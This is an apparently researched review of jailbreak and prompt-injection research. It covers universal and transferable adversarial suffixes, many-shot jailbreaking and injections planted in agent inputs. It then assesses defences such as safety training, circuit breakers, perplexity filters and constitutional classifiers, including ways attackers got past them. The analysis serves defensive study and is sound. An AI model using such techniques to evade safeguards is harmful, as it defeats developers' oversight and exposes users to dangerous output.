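Researchers called attacks "universal" before chat models existed. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed a single faint pattern that made an image classifier mislabel most natural photographs. Such patterns also worked well on other classifiers. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, applied the word to short token sequences that produce a chosen prediction when added to any input from a dataset. One trigger cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on sentence pairs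 where it had to recognise that one sentence implied the other. Another made a question-answering model give the same violent answer to 72% of "why" questions, so a trigger could be called universal without working every time.

Papers on jailbreaking use the words "universal" and "transfer" loosely. Ball and colleagues use "transfer" for attacks that carry over to other requests ("intra-model") and for attacks that carry over to other models ("inter-model"). A 2024 paper with "not universal" in its title is mainly about transfer between models.

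### One suffix on many requests

The best evidence for universal suffixes is still the 2023 result on Llama 2, where a suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of new ones. Zou and colleagues wanted a suffix that would make a model agree to "any choice of instruction". The new requests came from the same benchmark as the original 25 and covered the same themes, so the test does not show how well the suffix would work on very different requests.

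Suffixes made for one request carry over much less evenly. Ben-Tov and colleagues gave each of their 1,200 Gemma 2 suffixes a universality score, the share of 741 harmful requests on which it succeeded. Most suffixes scored above 2%, or about 15 requests, and the strongest scored between 20% and 60%. The search did not reward success on other requests, so the high scores are a side effect. A low score is weak evidence that a suffix carries over, since a model may answer a few of the 741 requests with no attack at all.

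On Llama 3.2 1B, a suffix made for one request rarely works on another. In one experiment, Ball and colleagues used ordinary GCG to make 100 suffixes, five for each of 20 requests, and tried every suffix on every request. Only 29 of the 2,000 pairings succeeded, about 1.5%, even though the pairings included each suffix with the request it was made for.

GCG therefore doesn't always produce a universal suffix. Optimising the suffix on several requests helps a great deal, as does choosing a model that is easy to attack. The agent study found limits even for texts optimised on many tasks. It optimised universal injections on 18 task pairs in three domains, including email and banking, and held back a fourth domain, travel booking, for testing. On Qwen3-4B, the GCG texts worked less well the more the test tasks differed from those used in the search, which suggests that the texts had partly adapted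 to the search tasks.

### Which requests a suffix works on

Ball and colleagues looked for properties that predict when a suffix will work on a new request. They used 100 harmful requests and four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, they ran GCG on every request with 100 random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes. They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, a total of 990,000 pairings per model. They used a language model to judge the answers, and its judgments matched human labels in 98.65% of the cases they checked.

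Many different suffixes worked on some requests, and some suffixes worked on many requests. A few suffixes failed on the request they were optimized for but succeeded on others. Qwen was the easiest of the four models to jailbreak, and Llama 3.2 was the hardest.

The researchers tested whether a suffix works better on requests similar to the one it was made for, such as two requests about hacking. They measured the similarity in meaning between each pair of requests using both the model's own activations and a separate program that compares sentences. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes/no outcomes. Its coefficients show how the odds of success change when a property rises by one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two cases.

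The effect was largest on Qwen, where the coefficient for similarity was 0.651, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9 (e^0.651). A suffix with a 1% chance of working on an average request would have just under a 2% chance on a request one standard deviation closer in meaning. On Vicuna the coefficient was only 0.058, which multiplies the odds by 1.06.

Similarity between requests explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success on any model, and almost none on Vicuna. When the regression also allowed for differences between individual requests and individual suffixes, it explained 61% to 79%. Success depended heavily on which suffix and which request were used, but hardly at all on whether the request was about the same thing as the one the suffix was optimized for. That would make sense if suffixes weaken refusal in general.

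The researchers then tested three properties related to the refusal direction: how strongly the request alone points along it, how far the suffix pushes the request away from it, and how far the suffix shifts the request orthogonally to it. The table gives the coefficients from a regression that includes all three. A positive coefficient means that higher values of the property are associated with success.

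| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

On Qwen, increasing the suffix push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 21. In the earlier example, this would raise a 1% chance to about 18%. The push was the strongest predictor on every model except Vicuna, where the request mattered more. The estimated effect of the orthogonal shift is positive on some models and negative on others. When tested alone, the shift was associated with success on all four models, so its apparent effect may be partly due to the push.

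These statistics explain an attack's success better than they predict it. Calculating the push requires running the model on the request with the suffix attached and reading its activations, which an outsider cannot do on a closed model. On Llama 3.2, the most resistant model, the three properties left about four fifths of the variation in success unexplained.

The researchers rewrote each request in ten ways and found that versions pointing more strongly along the refusal direction tended to be harder to jailbreak. This is some evidence that the link is causal, but the correlations were weak, at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

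### From open models to ChatGPT, Claude and PaLM in 2023

The transfer results made the 2023 paper famous because they suggested that anyone with an open model could attack commercial ones. Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using versions of Vicuna and a third using versions of Vicuna and Guanaco together, then joined all three into one longer suffix. They tested these on five closed models with 388 harmful requests.

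| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain instruction to begin with agreement | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
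| Any of the four texts | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The best-known figures come from the bottom row, which counts a request as a success if any of the four texts worked on it. That is a fair measure of what a patient attacker can do, but not of how well a single string transfers. One Vicuna suffix got about a third of the requests past GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and none past Claude 2. The 2.1% for Claude 2 in the bottom row is eight requests out of 388.

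Even the row for the Vicuna suffixes slightly overstates an attacker's chance of success, because it reports the better of two suffixes, chosen after the test. An attacker would not know in advance which one to send. The extra tries that the researchers allowed on PaLM 2 also raised its rates.

The suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. If the better Vicuna suffix and the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix had succeeded independently on GPT-4, at least one would have worked on about 54% of requests (1 − 0.655 × 0.709). In fact, at least one of all four texts succeeded on only 46.9%. As in the later study of open models, many suffixes seem to work on some requests, while almost none work on others.

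No single suffix worked best on every model. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4. Joining the suffixes into one string worked very well on GPT-3.5 but badly on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the long string and replied with a request for clarification. A longer search sometimes fitted the suffix too closely to the open models used to make it, so it transferred less well to others.

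Some numbers in the paper's text differ from those in its table. The introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the overview of results gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The overview's GPT-4 figure differs from the table's by about 26 requests. The overview also attributes its rates to suffixes made on two Vicuna models, whereas the bottom row of the table includes Guanaco. The table's figures are safer to cite because the paper explains how the researchers counted them.

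The suffixes often transferred better to other open models, several of which complied with nearly all requests. But Pythia-12B, one of these, complied just as often when simply told to begin with agreement, so its compliance is weak evidence for the suffixes' effect. The suffixes worked markedly less often on ChatGLM-6B, another open model.

### Did ChatGPT's answers make ChatGPT easier to attack?

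Zou and colleagues warned against reading the table as proof that newer models resist suffixes better. Vicuna's developers had trained it on answers from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and research on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. A suffix made on Vicuna might therefore work on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had partly learned to behave like it.

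*TAO-Attack* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A suffix developed on Vicuna with a newer search method succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models remained low.

The results in the 2023 table only partly support the distillation explanation. Suffixes made on Vicuna alone should show the effect of distillation most clearly, yet they worked about equally well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (34.3% and 34.5%). They worked better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4 only when the researchers added Guanaco or joined the suffixes. Distillation from ChatGPT also doesn't explain why a third of the requests worked on PaLM 2, a Google model. The researchers suggest that some transfer may be normal between models trained on similar text.

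Claude 2's low rates may also reflect screening, because Anthropic's chat site seemed to check requests before the model saw them, though its programming interface did not. The researchers did get harmful answers from Claude 2 in individual cases by making some manual changes to the request.

To test whether distillation explains the high success rates on GPT-3.5, Zou and colleagues proposed distilling an open model from Claude or GPT-4, making suffixes on it, and seeing whether they work unusually well on the original. They did not run this test. Until someone does, the explanation is plausible but shouldn't be relied on to predict the rate on any other model.

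### Transfer between open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested how well suffixes, which they call triggers, transfer among 13 open models. They found that transfer was inconsistent and that models differed significantly in how well they resisted the suffixes. The title overstates the result, since a suffix that fails on a second model may still be universal on the first. The published version uses the more precise "not consistently transferable".

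Meade and colleagues disagree with the 2023 paper less than the titles suggest. In that paper, Zou and colleagues reported success rates from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the target. Meade and colleagues reject the inference from the successes that a suffix optimised on one model can be expected to jailbreak others, and the 2023 table doesn't justify that inference either.

Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B worked better on Qwen 2.5 3B than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. They describe Llama 3.2 as the more aligned of the two, meaning its safety training is more effective. So few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama that the regression showed no significant pattern among them.

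This may be because a search on a difficult model has to find stronger suffixes, or because Qwen is easier to attack in general. Qwen was also the most vulnerable of the four models to suffixes found on it, so its weakness must explain at least part of the difference. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing suffixes from both models on a third.

*Snare* (2026) compares suffixes from three open models on a range of other models, and those from Llama 3 8B carried over best. This supports the idea that some models are better sources than others, but it doesn't establish that strong safety training is the reason. Vicuna is easy to jailbreak, yet in 2023 suffixes made on it worked on about a third of the requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

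The same paper shows that transfer can fail even between models that share an architecture and most of their weights. Its experiments compared open models with versions adapted using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Suffixes almost never transferred between the original and adapted models in either direction. However, the adaptation was designed to defend against suffix searches, so ordinary fine-tuning might disrupt transfer much less.

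### Closed models from 2025

The most recent cross-model figures come from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026), which tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study optimised injections with GCG on Qwen3-4B and sent them unchanged to seven other models. "Single-task" injections targeted one combination of user task and planted instruction, and "universal" injections targeted many.

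| Model | Single-task texts | Universal texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The paper summarises the success rates within the Qwen family as about 25% to 36%, which leaves out the slightly lower rates for the thinking version. These rates don't show how much of the original effect survived. On Qwen3-32B, for example, the universal texts kept about three quarters of their effect (36.0 out of 47.5) and the single-task texts about 40% (24.7 out of 61.3).

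Universal texts did better than single-task ones on all three larger Qwen models, although they had done worse on Qwen3-4B. A text that has to work on many tasks may rely less on the peculiarities of one model. If so, universality and transferability support each other, which was the hope behind optimising over several requests and several models at once in the 2023 paper.

This experiment tested prompt injection, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5 refuses harmful requests. The attacker's text was in material the agent read during another task, such as an email or a calendar entry. It contained a plainly worded instruction, for example to send a message or delete a file, with optimised tokens on both sides. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the action in a simulated environment. Many of these actions would be harmless if the user had asked for them, so resisting the attack depends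 on identifying who gave the instruction. A jailbreak has to overcome a refusal based on what the user wants, and GPT-5 could be better at resisting one kind of attack than the other.

The sample also had only 20 task pairs. The researchers chose cases that had already worked on Qwen3-4B, which makes the loss on other models look somewhat larger than it is.

Some of the success within the Qwen family may not be due to the optimised tokens. In the wider tests on Qwen3-4B, the instruction alone worked about 25% of the time in a workplace-messaging domain and 20% in banking, though almost never in the other two domains. The larger Qwen models might likewise have obeyed some of the instructions without the optimised tokens.

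Transferred texts worked less often on GPT-5 than an attack run directly against it. The study also used a black-box method in which a second language model writes injections in ordinary language, sends them to the target and improves them based on the replies. The universal version of this method, run directly against GPT-5 on all 80 task pairs, succeeded in 4.7% of trials and worked at least once on 30% of the pairs in four attempts. GCG texts transferred from open models succeeded in less than 1% of trials. The black-box method was also about twice as effective as GCG on Qwen3-4B, so only part of its advantage on GPT-5 comes from having access to the target.

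### The many-shot attack on other models and other topics

In their main cross-model test, Anil and colleagues found that the many-shot method worked on all five models they tried: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make each model adopt the harmful behaviour, and the negative log-likelihood eventually followed a power law in each case. The models came from four companies, and the researchers had not fitted the prompts to any of them. No single suffix in the 2023 table worked nearly as consistently across models.

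However, the researchers used only a mild task, answering yes/no questions about malign personality traits. Following a pattern of one-word answers is much easier than writing dangerous instructions. In long prompts, Claude 2.0 gave the malign answer to nearly every personality question, but it still refused many malicious requests in the longest ones.

Short questions also made the comparison possible, because Llama 2 could take in only 4,096 tokens, enough for 128 demonstrations of 32 tokens each, question and answer included. The results therefore show that the method works on models from several developers, but not that 128 demonstrations would get harmful instructions out of all of them.

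Anil and colleagues report that Anthropic told other developers about the attack before publishing it. Developers may therefore have trained later models to resist it, which is consistent with the less regular results on newer open models.

The attack also carries over to new topics if the demonstrations are varied enough, as the experiment with deception requests on Claude 2.0 showed. Anil and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the categories they tested. The separate team that repeated the attack on HarmBench also found that variety mattered.

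Demonstrations on mixed topics make the attack more useful to someone who lacks expertise. A person who wants help with a biological weapon presumably has no correct answers about biological weapons to put in the prompt, so the attack would fail if the demonstrations had to match the topic. With mixed topics, the attacker can use whatever harmful answers are easy to obtain and ask for the one that isn't. The experiment on deception shows that this can work in principle, though it doesn't show that the model's answer on a difficult technical subject would be correct.

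Anil and colleagues suggest from these results that a long enough prompt with diverse enough demonstrations could be a "universal" jailbreak, but they did not build one. Their success rates are averages over many random selections of demonstrations, so they apply to a kind of prompt rather than one fixed text. Kim and colleagues found no consistent benefit from mixing topics on open models, which is a further reason for caution.

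### How far the attacks deserve the two words

It is fair to call some suffixes universal if the claim names the model. A suffix optimised on a few dozen requests worked on most similar requests to Llama 2, and some suffixes optimised for a single request worked on more than half of the requests tried on Gemma 2. Neither result shows that one string can make a model answer any request. The universality of many-shot prompts is still a conjecture, although the method is not limited to one topic.

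In 2023, it was accurate to call adversarial suffixes transferable for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but wrong for Claude 2. Later evidence suggests that suffixes often carry over within a model family, though at reduced strength, and much less reliably between families. For the closed models of 2025, the low success rates come from tests of instructions planted for agents, so the rate for harmful requests could be higher or lower. Any claim that a suffix is transferable should therefore include which model it came from, which model it worked on and how many texts the attacker was allowed to try.

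Weak transfer protects closed models more than open ones, since anyone can run a new search on a model whose weights are public. But it may protect some closed models less than the agent study suggests. If suffixes carry over within a family, attackers could search for them on a small open model and use them on a larger closed one from the same developer. The study did not test this, because its only family was Qwen.

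## Defences in training, in the prompt and around the model

A developer can train the model differently, change the prompt before it reaches the model, or run separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Many-shot prompts and optimised suffixes have different weaknesses, so a defence that stops one attack may do nothing against the other.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Researchers usually test a defence with attacks designed before it, but a real attacker can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

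A low success rate against fixed attacks therefore shows only that known attacks fail, and the rate for a determined attacker may be far higher. A high rate is more informative, because an attacker can always use a known attack. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether they could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. A defence they broke may still stop people who copy an attack from the internet.

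### Safety training raises the intercept

Anil and colleagues tracked the many-shot curve while models went through the two standard kinds of safety training, supervised learning from good answers and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. Harmful answers started out less likely, but extra demonstrations still made them more likely at about the same pace. The floor K didn't shift much either. (One figure caption describes the intercept as falling, but it also describes harmful answers as becoming less likely, which means a higher intercept.)

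The researchers then trained on the attack itself. In the supervised version, they trained the model to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts with up to ten demonstrations, then tested it with up to 30. In the reinforcement learning version, they used a smaller Claude 2.0 model, replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot ones, and penalised harmful answers. Again, only the intercept rose. The training did flatten the curve for harmless demonstrations, because the model had already learned to give harmless answers without them.

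A higher intercept may still be enough to prevent the attack if the context window is limited. In the worked example, where α is 0.5, raising the logarithm of the intercept by one multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by e², or about 7.4. The attacker then needs about 470 demonstrations instead of 64, or roughly 118,000 tokens instead of 16,000. That prompt is too long for a window of 100,000 tokens but fits easily in a window of a million.

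Anil and colleagues accept that this might suffice for models with limited context windows, but their main doubt is about combined attacks. Adding a second jailbreak to the demonstrations can lower the intercept again, which reduces the required length as quickly as it had increased.

The developer could also shorten the model's context window. In their summary for Anthropic, Anil and colleagues call this the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but they would rather not take long inputs away from users. Even a short window wouldn't stop every version of the attack, since it worked on Llama 2 within 4,096 tokens when the prompts used yes/no personality questions.

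### Training that flattened the curve

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports a better result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two researchers fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples: many-shot attacks that ended in a proper answer, ordinary conversations, and number puzzles that the model had to solve from examples in the prompt. In half of the attacks, invented labels replaced the real markers between turns. Attackers have to invent labels when the company hosting a model strips the real markers from user input, a step called input sanitisation.

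The researchers tested three sets of harmful requests and one set of insults, with 48 demonstrations in most cases but 28 for the third harmful set. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge, rated the model's answer appropriate.

| | Original model, real markers | Original model, invented labels | Fine-tuned model, real markers | Fine-tuned model, invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
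| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Sanitisation alone almost eliminated harmful answers to the three sets of requests, but the model still insulted users most of the time. Fine-tuning worked on all four sets, including two that the researchers had not used in training.

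Fine-tuning also changed the exponent, which Anil and colleagues had been unable to do. On the insults and two of the harmful sets, the curve flattened or rose slightly, so further demonstrations no longer helped the attacker. On the first harmful set, it still sloped downwards. The researchers project that the fine-tuned model would start to fail on that set at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens.

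They describe this length as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues sent prompts of up to 128,000 tokens to models from the same Llama 3.1 family. If the projection is right, an attack long enough to break the fine-tuned model would fit in a prompt of that size.

The researchers credit the better result to the invented labels in their training data. Without those examples, the model did not generalise beyond its training set. They also suspect that sanitisation worked so well partly because a small model has trouble with unfamiliar labels that a larger model might understand.

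The two studies also differ in the length of their training prompts. Anil and colleagues trained on only up to ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30. The later study trained on up to 49 harmful demonstrations or 65 insults and tested on up to 48. It shows that training can flatten the curve for one small model at lengths the training covered. It did not test whether the curve stays flat beyond those lengths, where the earlier method failed. The researchers suggest that training on longer attacks might solve the problem if it arises.

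The side effects were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, and it could still learn a new task from examples. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a standard conversation test, against 7.85 before, which is not a significant difference. But it had lost some of its explanatory style, and when two judge models compared ordinary conversations side by side, both preferred the original model's answers, by 53% to 22% and 53% to 18%.

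The researchers also trained the model to predict both its own refusals and the fake assistant's harmful answers, hoping it would learn to tell the two speakers apart. This riskier method flattened the curve very well, but they abandoned it because the model might also have been learning to behave like the fake assistant.

### Training against suffixes

In adversarial training against suffixes, the developer searches for suffixes that work on the current model, trains the model to refuse requests that contain them, and repeats the search on the new version. Nasr and colleagues say this method rests on the belief that a model trained on a diverse set of known attacks will learn to resist unknown ones.

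The repeated searches take a lot of compute. At the speed of the agent experiments on Qwen3-4B, finding a thousand suffixes would take about 1,500 hours of chip time, and the next round of training would make many of them obsolete. Latent adversarial training avoids the token search by perturbing the model's activations directly. Qi and colleagues' training on recovery from harmful openings used no suffixes, but it also made GCG less successful.

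Circuit breakers are a training method that disrupts harmful answers while the model is writing them. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs it on the same text as the model being trained. Training pushes the trained model's activations away from the direction of the copy's on harmful text and keeps them close to the copy's on harmless text. For example, if the copy's activation on a harmful answer is (3, 4) and training moves the trained model's to (4, −3), their dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the two are at right angles.

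An adversarial suffix relies on the model continuing after an agreeing first line. A model with circuit breakers may still write that line, but its activations then no longer support the rest of the answer, and it tends to stop or produce nonsense. The method adds no computation when the model is in use, but it depends on the examples of harmful text chosen for training, and other kinds of harmful text may not trigger it. Circuit breakers were among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, so a low success rate for standard GCG is weak evidence that circuit breakers would stop an attacker who knows about them.

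### Warnings and safety demonstrations

Anyone who runs a service on top of a model can defend it by adding text to the prompt, even without access to the weights. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on Claude 2.0, using requests about deception and an attack with 205 demonstrations. The attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence. Putting examples of refusals before the user's text lowered this only to 54%, while putting plain-language warnings before and after the text lowered it to 2%.

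The position of the added text may explain much of this difference. The refusals came before all 205 harmful demonstrations, whereas one of the warnings came after them. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two defences also differed in wording. Anil and colleagues left measuring side effects to later work. A model given a warning about jailbreaks with every message might treat ordinary questions about medicines or locks as suspicious.

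Chen and colleagues put a single safety demonstration, consisting of a harmful question and a refusal, at the end of the prompt, after the user's request. The demonstration is the same for every user. They expected it to counteract the drift that harmful demonstrations cause in the model's activations. The table gives success rates for many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests, and the time each defence added to a request on the Llama model.

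| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 39.5% | – |
| Filter for improbable text | 56.5% | 35.5% | 0.9 s |
| Ten refusal examples | 55.0% | 34.0% | 0.3 s |
| Ranking five candidate answers | 52.0% | 31.5% | 7.5 s |
| Fine-tuning on multi-turn attacks (MUSE) | 25.0% | 14.5% | – |
| One safety demonstration at the end | 4.2% | 3.5% | 0.05 s |

The single demonstration reduced the attacks' success rate from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had less to prevent on these two models because they already resisted most of the attacks.

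The paper presents these as results for 32 demonstrations, but its test of longer prompts suggests otherwise. In that test, Llama's rate was 63.5% with 64 demonstrations, while Qwen's was 22.0% with 32 and reached 39.5% only in longer prompts. The size of the improvement at 32 demonstrations is therefore uncertain. The defended rates stayed low in prompts of up to 256 demonstrations.

Side effects were minor in Chen and colleagues' tests. Llama's average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Its rate of wrongly refusing harmless prompts rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. Fine-tuning with MUSE raised those rates to 28.0% and 17.0%. Qwen's rate doubled on one test, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

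All the attacks in the main comparison are older than the defence. Two of them use conversations that escalate over several turns, and the added demonstration cut their success to 0% on all four models. That is impressive for one fixed example, but an attacker who knew about the example could write a prompt designed to get around it. The demonstration and the attack both reach the model as input text, so the defence's effect also depends on how the model processes them together.

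### Filters and random changes against suffixes

A suffix made of gibberish is easy to notice because a language model finds it very improbable. Filters usually measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average negative log-likelihood per token)

If the tokens of an ordinary English request have an average negative log-likelihood of 3, its perplexity is about 20. A gibberish suffix might average 9, which gives a perplexity of about 8,100. The filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a chosen limit.

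The average can hide a short suffix in a long text. Adding 20 tokens of this gibberish to 1,000 ordinary tokens raises the average only from 3 to about 3.1, and the perplexity from 20 to about 23. A filter can check short stretches of text separately instead, but then computer code, chemical names and misspelt words can look improbable too. A low limit blocks some of these legitimate texts, and a high one lets through partly readable suffixes, like some that Zou and colleagues found.

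The filter has little to detect in many-shot prompts, because their invented dialogues are fluent text. As expected, it lowered the attack's success rate on Llama by only seven percentage points in tests by Chen and colleagues. This result does not measure how well the filter stops GCG.

Random perturbation can disrupt a GCG suffix because GCG fits the suffix to the model token by token, so a few changed characters can ruin it. A person or a model can still understand a request with a few typing errors. The service makes several copies of the prompt, changes different characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and refuses the request if most copies lead to a refusal.

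Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens, each token has a 10% chance of being changed, and any change stops the suffix from working. The suffix then works in about 12% of copies (0.9²⁰), and the chance that it works in a majority of nine copies is about 0.2%. In practice, a suffix may still work after some changes. If it had a 50% chance of working in each copy, it would work in a majority half of the time.

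The model must also run nine times for each request, once per copy, and the random errors can spoil answers about code or numbers, where one character matters. Many-shot prompts should be much harder to disrupt this way, because a hundred demonstrations with spelling mistakes still show an assistant complying.

### Classifiers around the model

A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built mainly to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output.

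The researchers began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model wrote questions and answers on these subjects. To vary them, the researchers translated and reworded them and added known jailbreaks, then trained the classifiers on the results. If the rules change, the developer can generate new training data from the revised list.

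After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the text as soon as the estimate passes a limit. It addresses both attacks because it doesn't read the prompt, and the answer still has to contain the dangerous information even if a suffix or a set of demonstrations gets the main model to comply. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking and GCG among the attacks it mitigates.

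To test the system, Anthropic invited 405 people to break it and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, meaning a strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in one domain, even if the prompt text changes between questions. About 183 people actively took part. The researchers estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), a figure that depends on self-reported time.

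Participants had to get answers to ten questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports answered all ten, though nine answered more than six. One report seemed at first to answer all ten, but only because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had detected harm. No successful report used many-shot jailbreaking. Participants did better by rewording questions to sound innocent or by getting very long answers, which scored points for their length.

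The test was adaptive because the participants knew how the system worked and could learn from failed attempts. The result is weaker because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would make it useless as a product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and by more on chemistry questions, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of a varied set of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. But red teamers (people paid to attack a system to test it) had spent their thousands of hours on the earlier version, and none had targeted this one.

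### The 2026 classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past the older design by making the input and the output each look harmless when read separately. Their solution is an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. Unlike an output-only classifier, it also reads any attack text in the prompt, which may be a drawback.

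The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce it. In the final system, a probe checks every conversation. It applies a simple formula to activations that the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then blocks or allows the answer based on the two scores combined.

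| System | Computing cost compared with the older pair | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute used by the older classifiers, not by the main model. If the older pair added about 24% to the main model's compute, like the 2025 version, the final system would add less than 1%. The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, while the system ran in the background. Some of the requests counted as refusals may have been dangerous, so the rate of false refusals could be lower. For scientists it could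 be higher, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifier did.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But their version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The clearest improvement is therefore the reduction in compute.

The researchers conclude that the final system, which went through an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, was the most robust of the four. But one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is very little evidence for that ranking. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, a system as weak as the older pair would show one or none in that many attempts about 12% of the time, and a system as strong as the two classifiers in sequence would do so about half the time. The questions and payments also changed between some of the tests.

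The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, and as universal only if it did so for all eight. Elsewhere in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions. By that definition, the one vulnerability in the final system might count as universal.

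Paid tests can also miss jailbreaks that more skilled attackers would find. No participant in the bounty programme answered all eight questions on the system with two classifiers in sequence. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for it.

### Whether layered defences are enough

For many products, a combination of these defences may well be enough. Most users never try to jailbreak a model, and most of those who do will copy a known attack, the kind that tests with fixed attacks cover. The defences also require few enough resources to be used together. If the model's training, an input check and an output check each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would get past all three.

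An attacker who gets past the defences may also receive worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Someone without the expertise to spot the mistakes could not rely on such answers.

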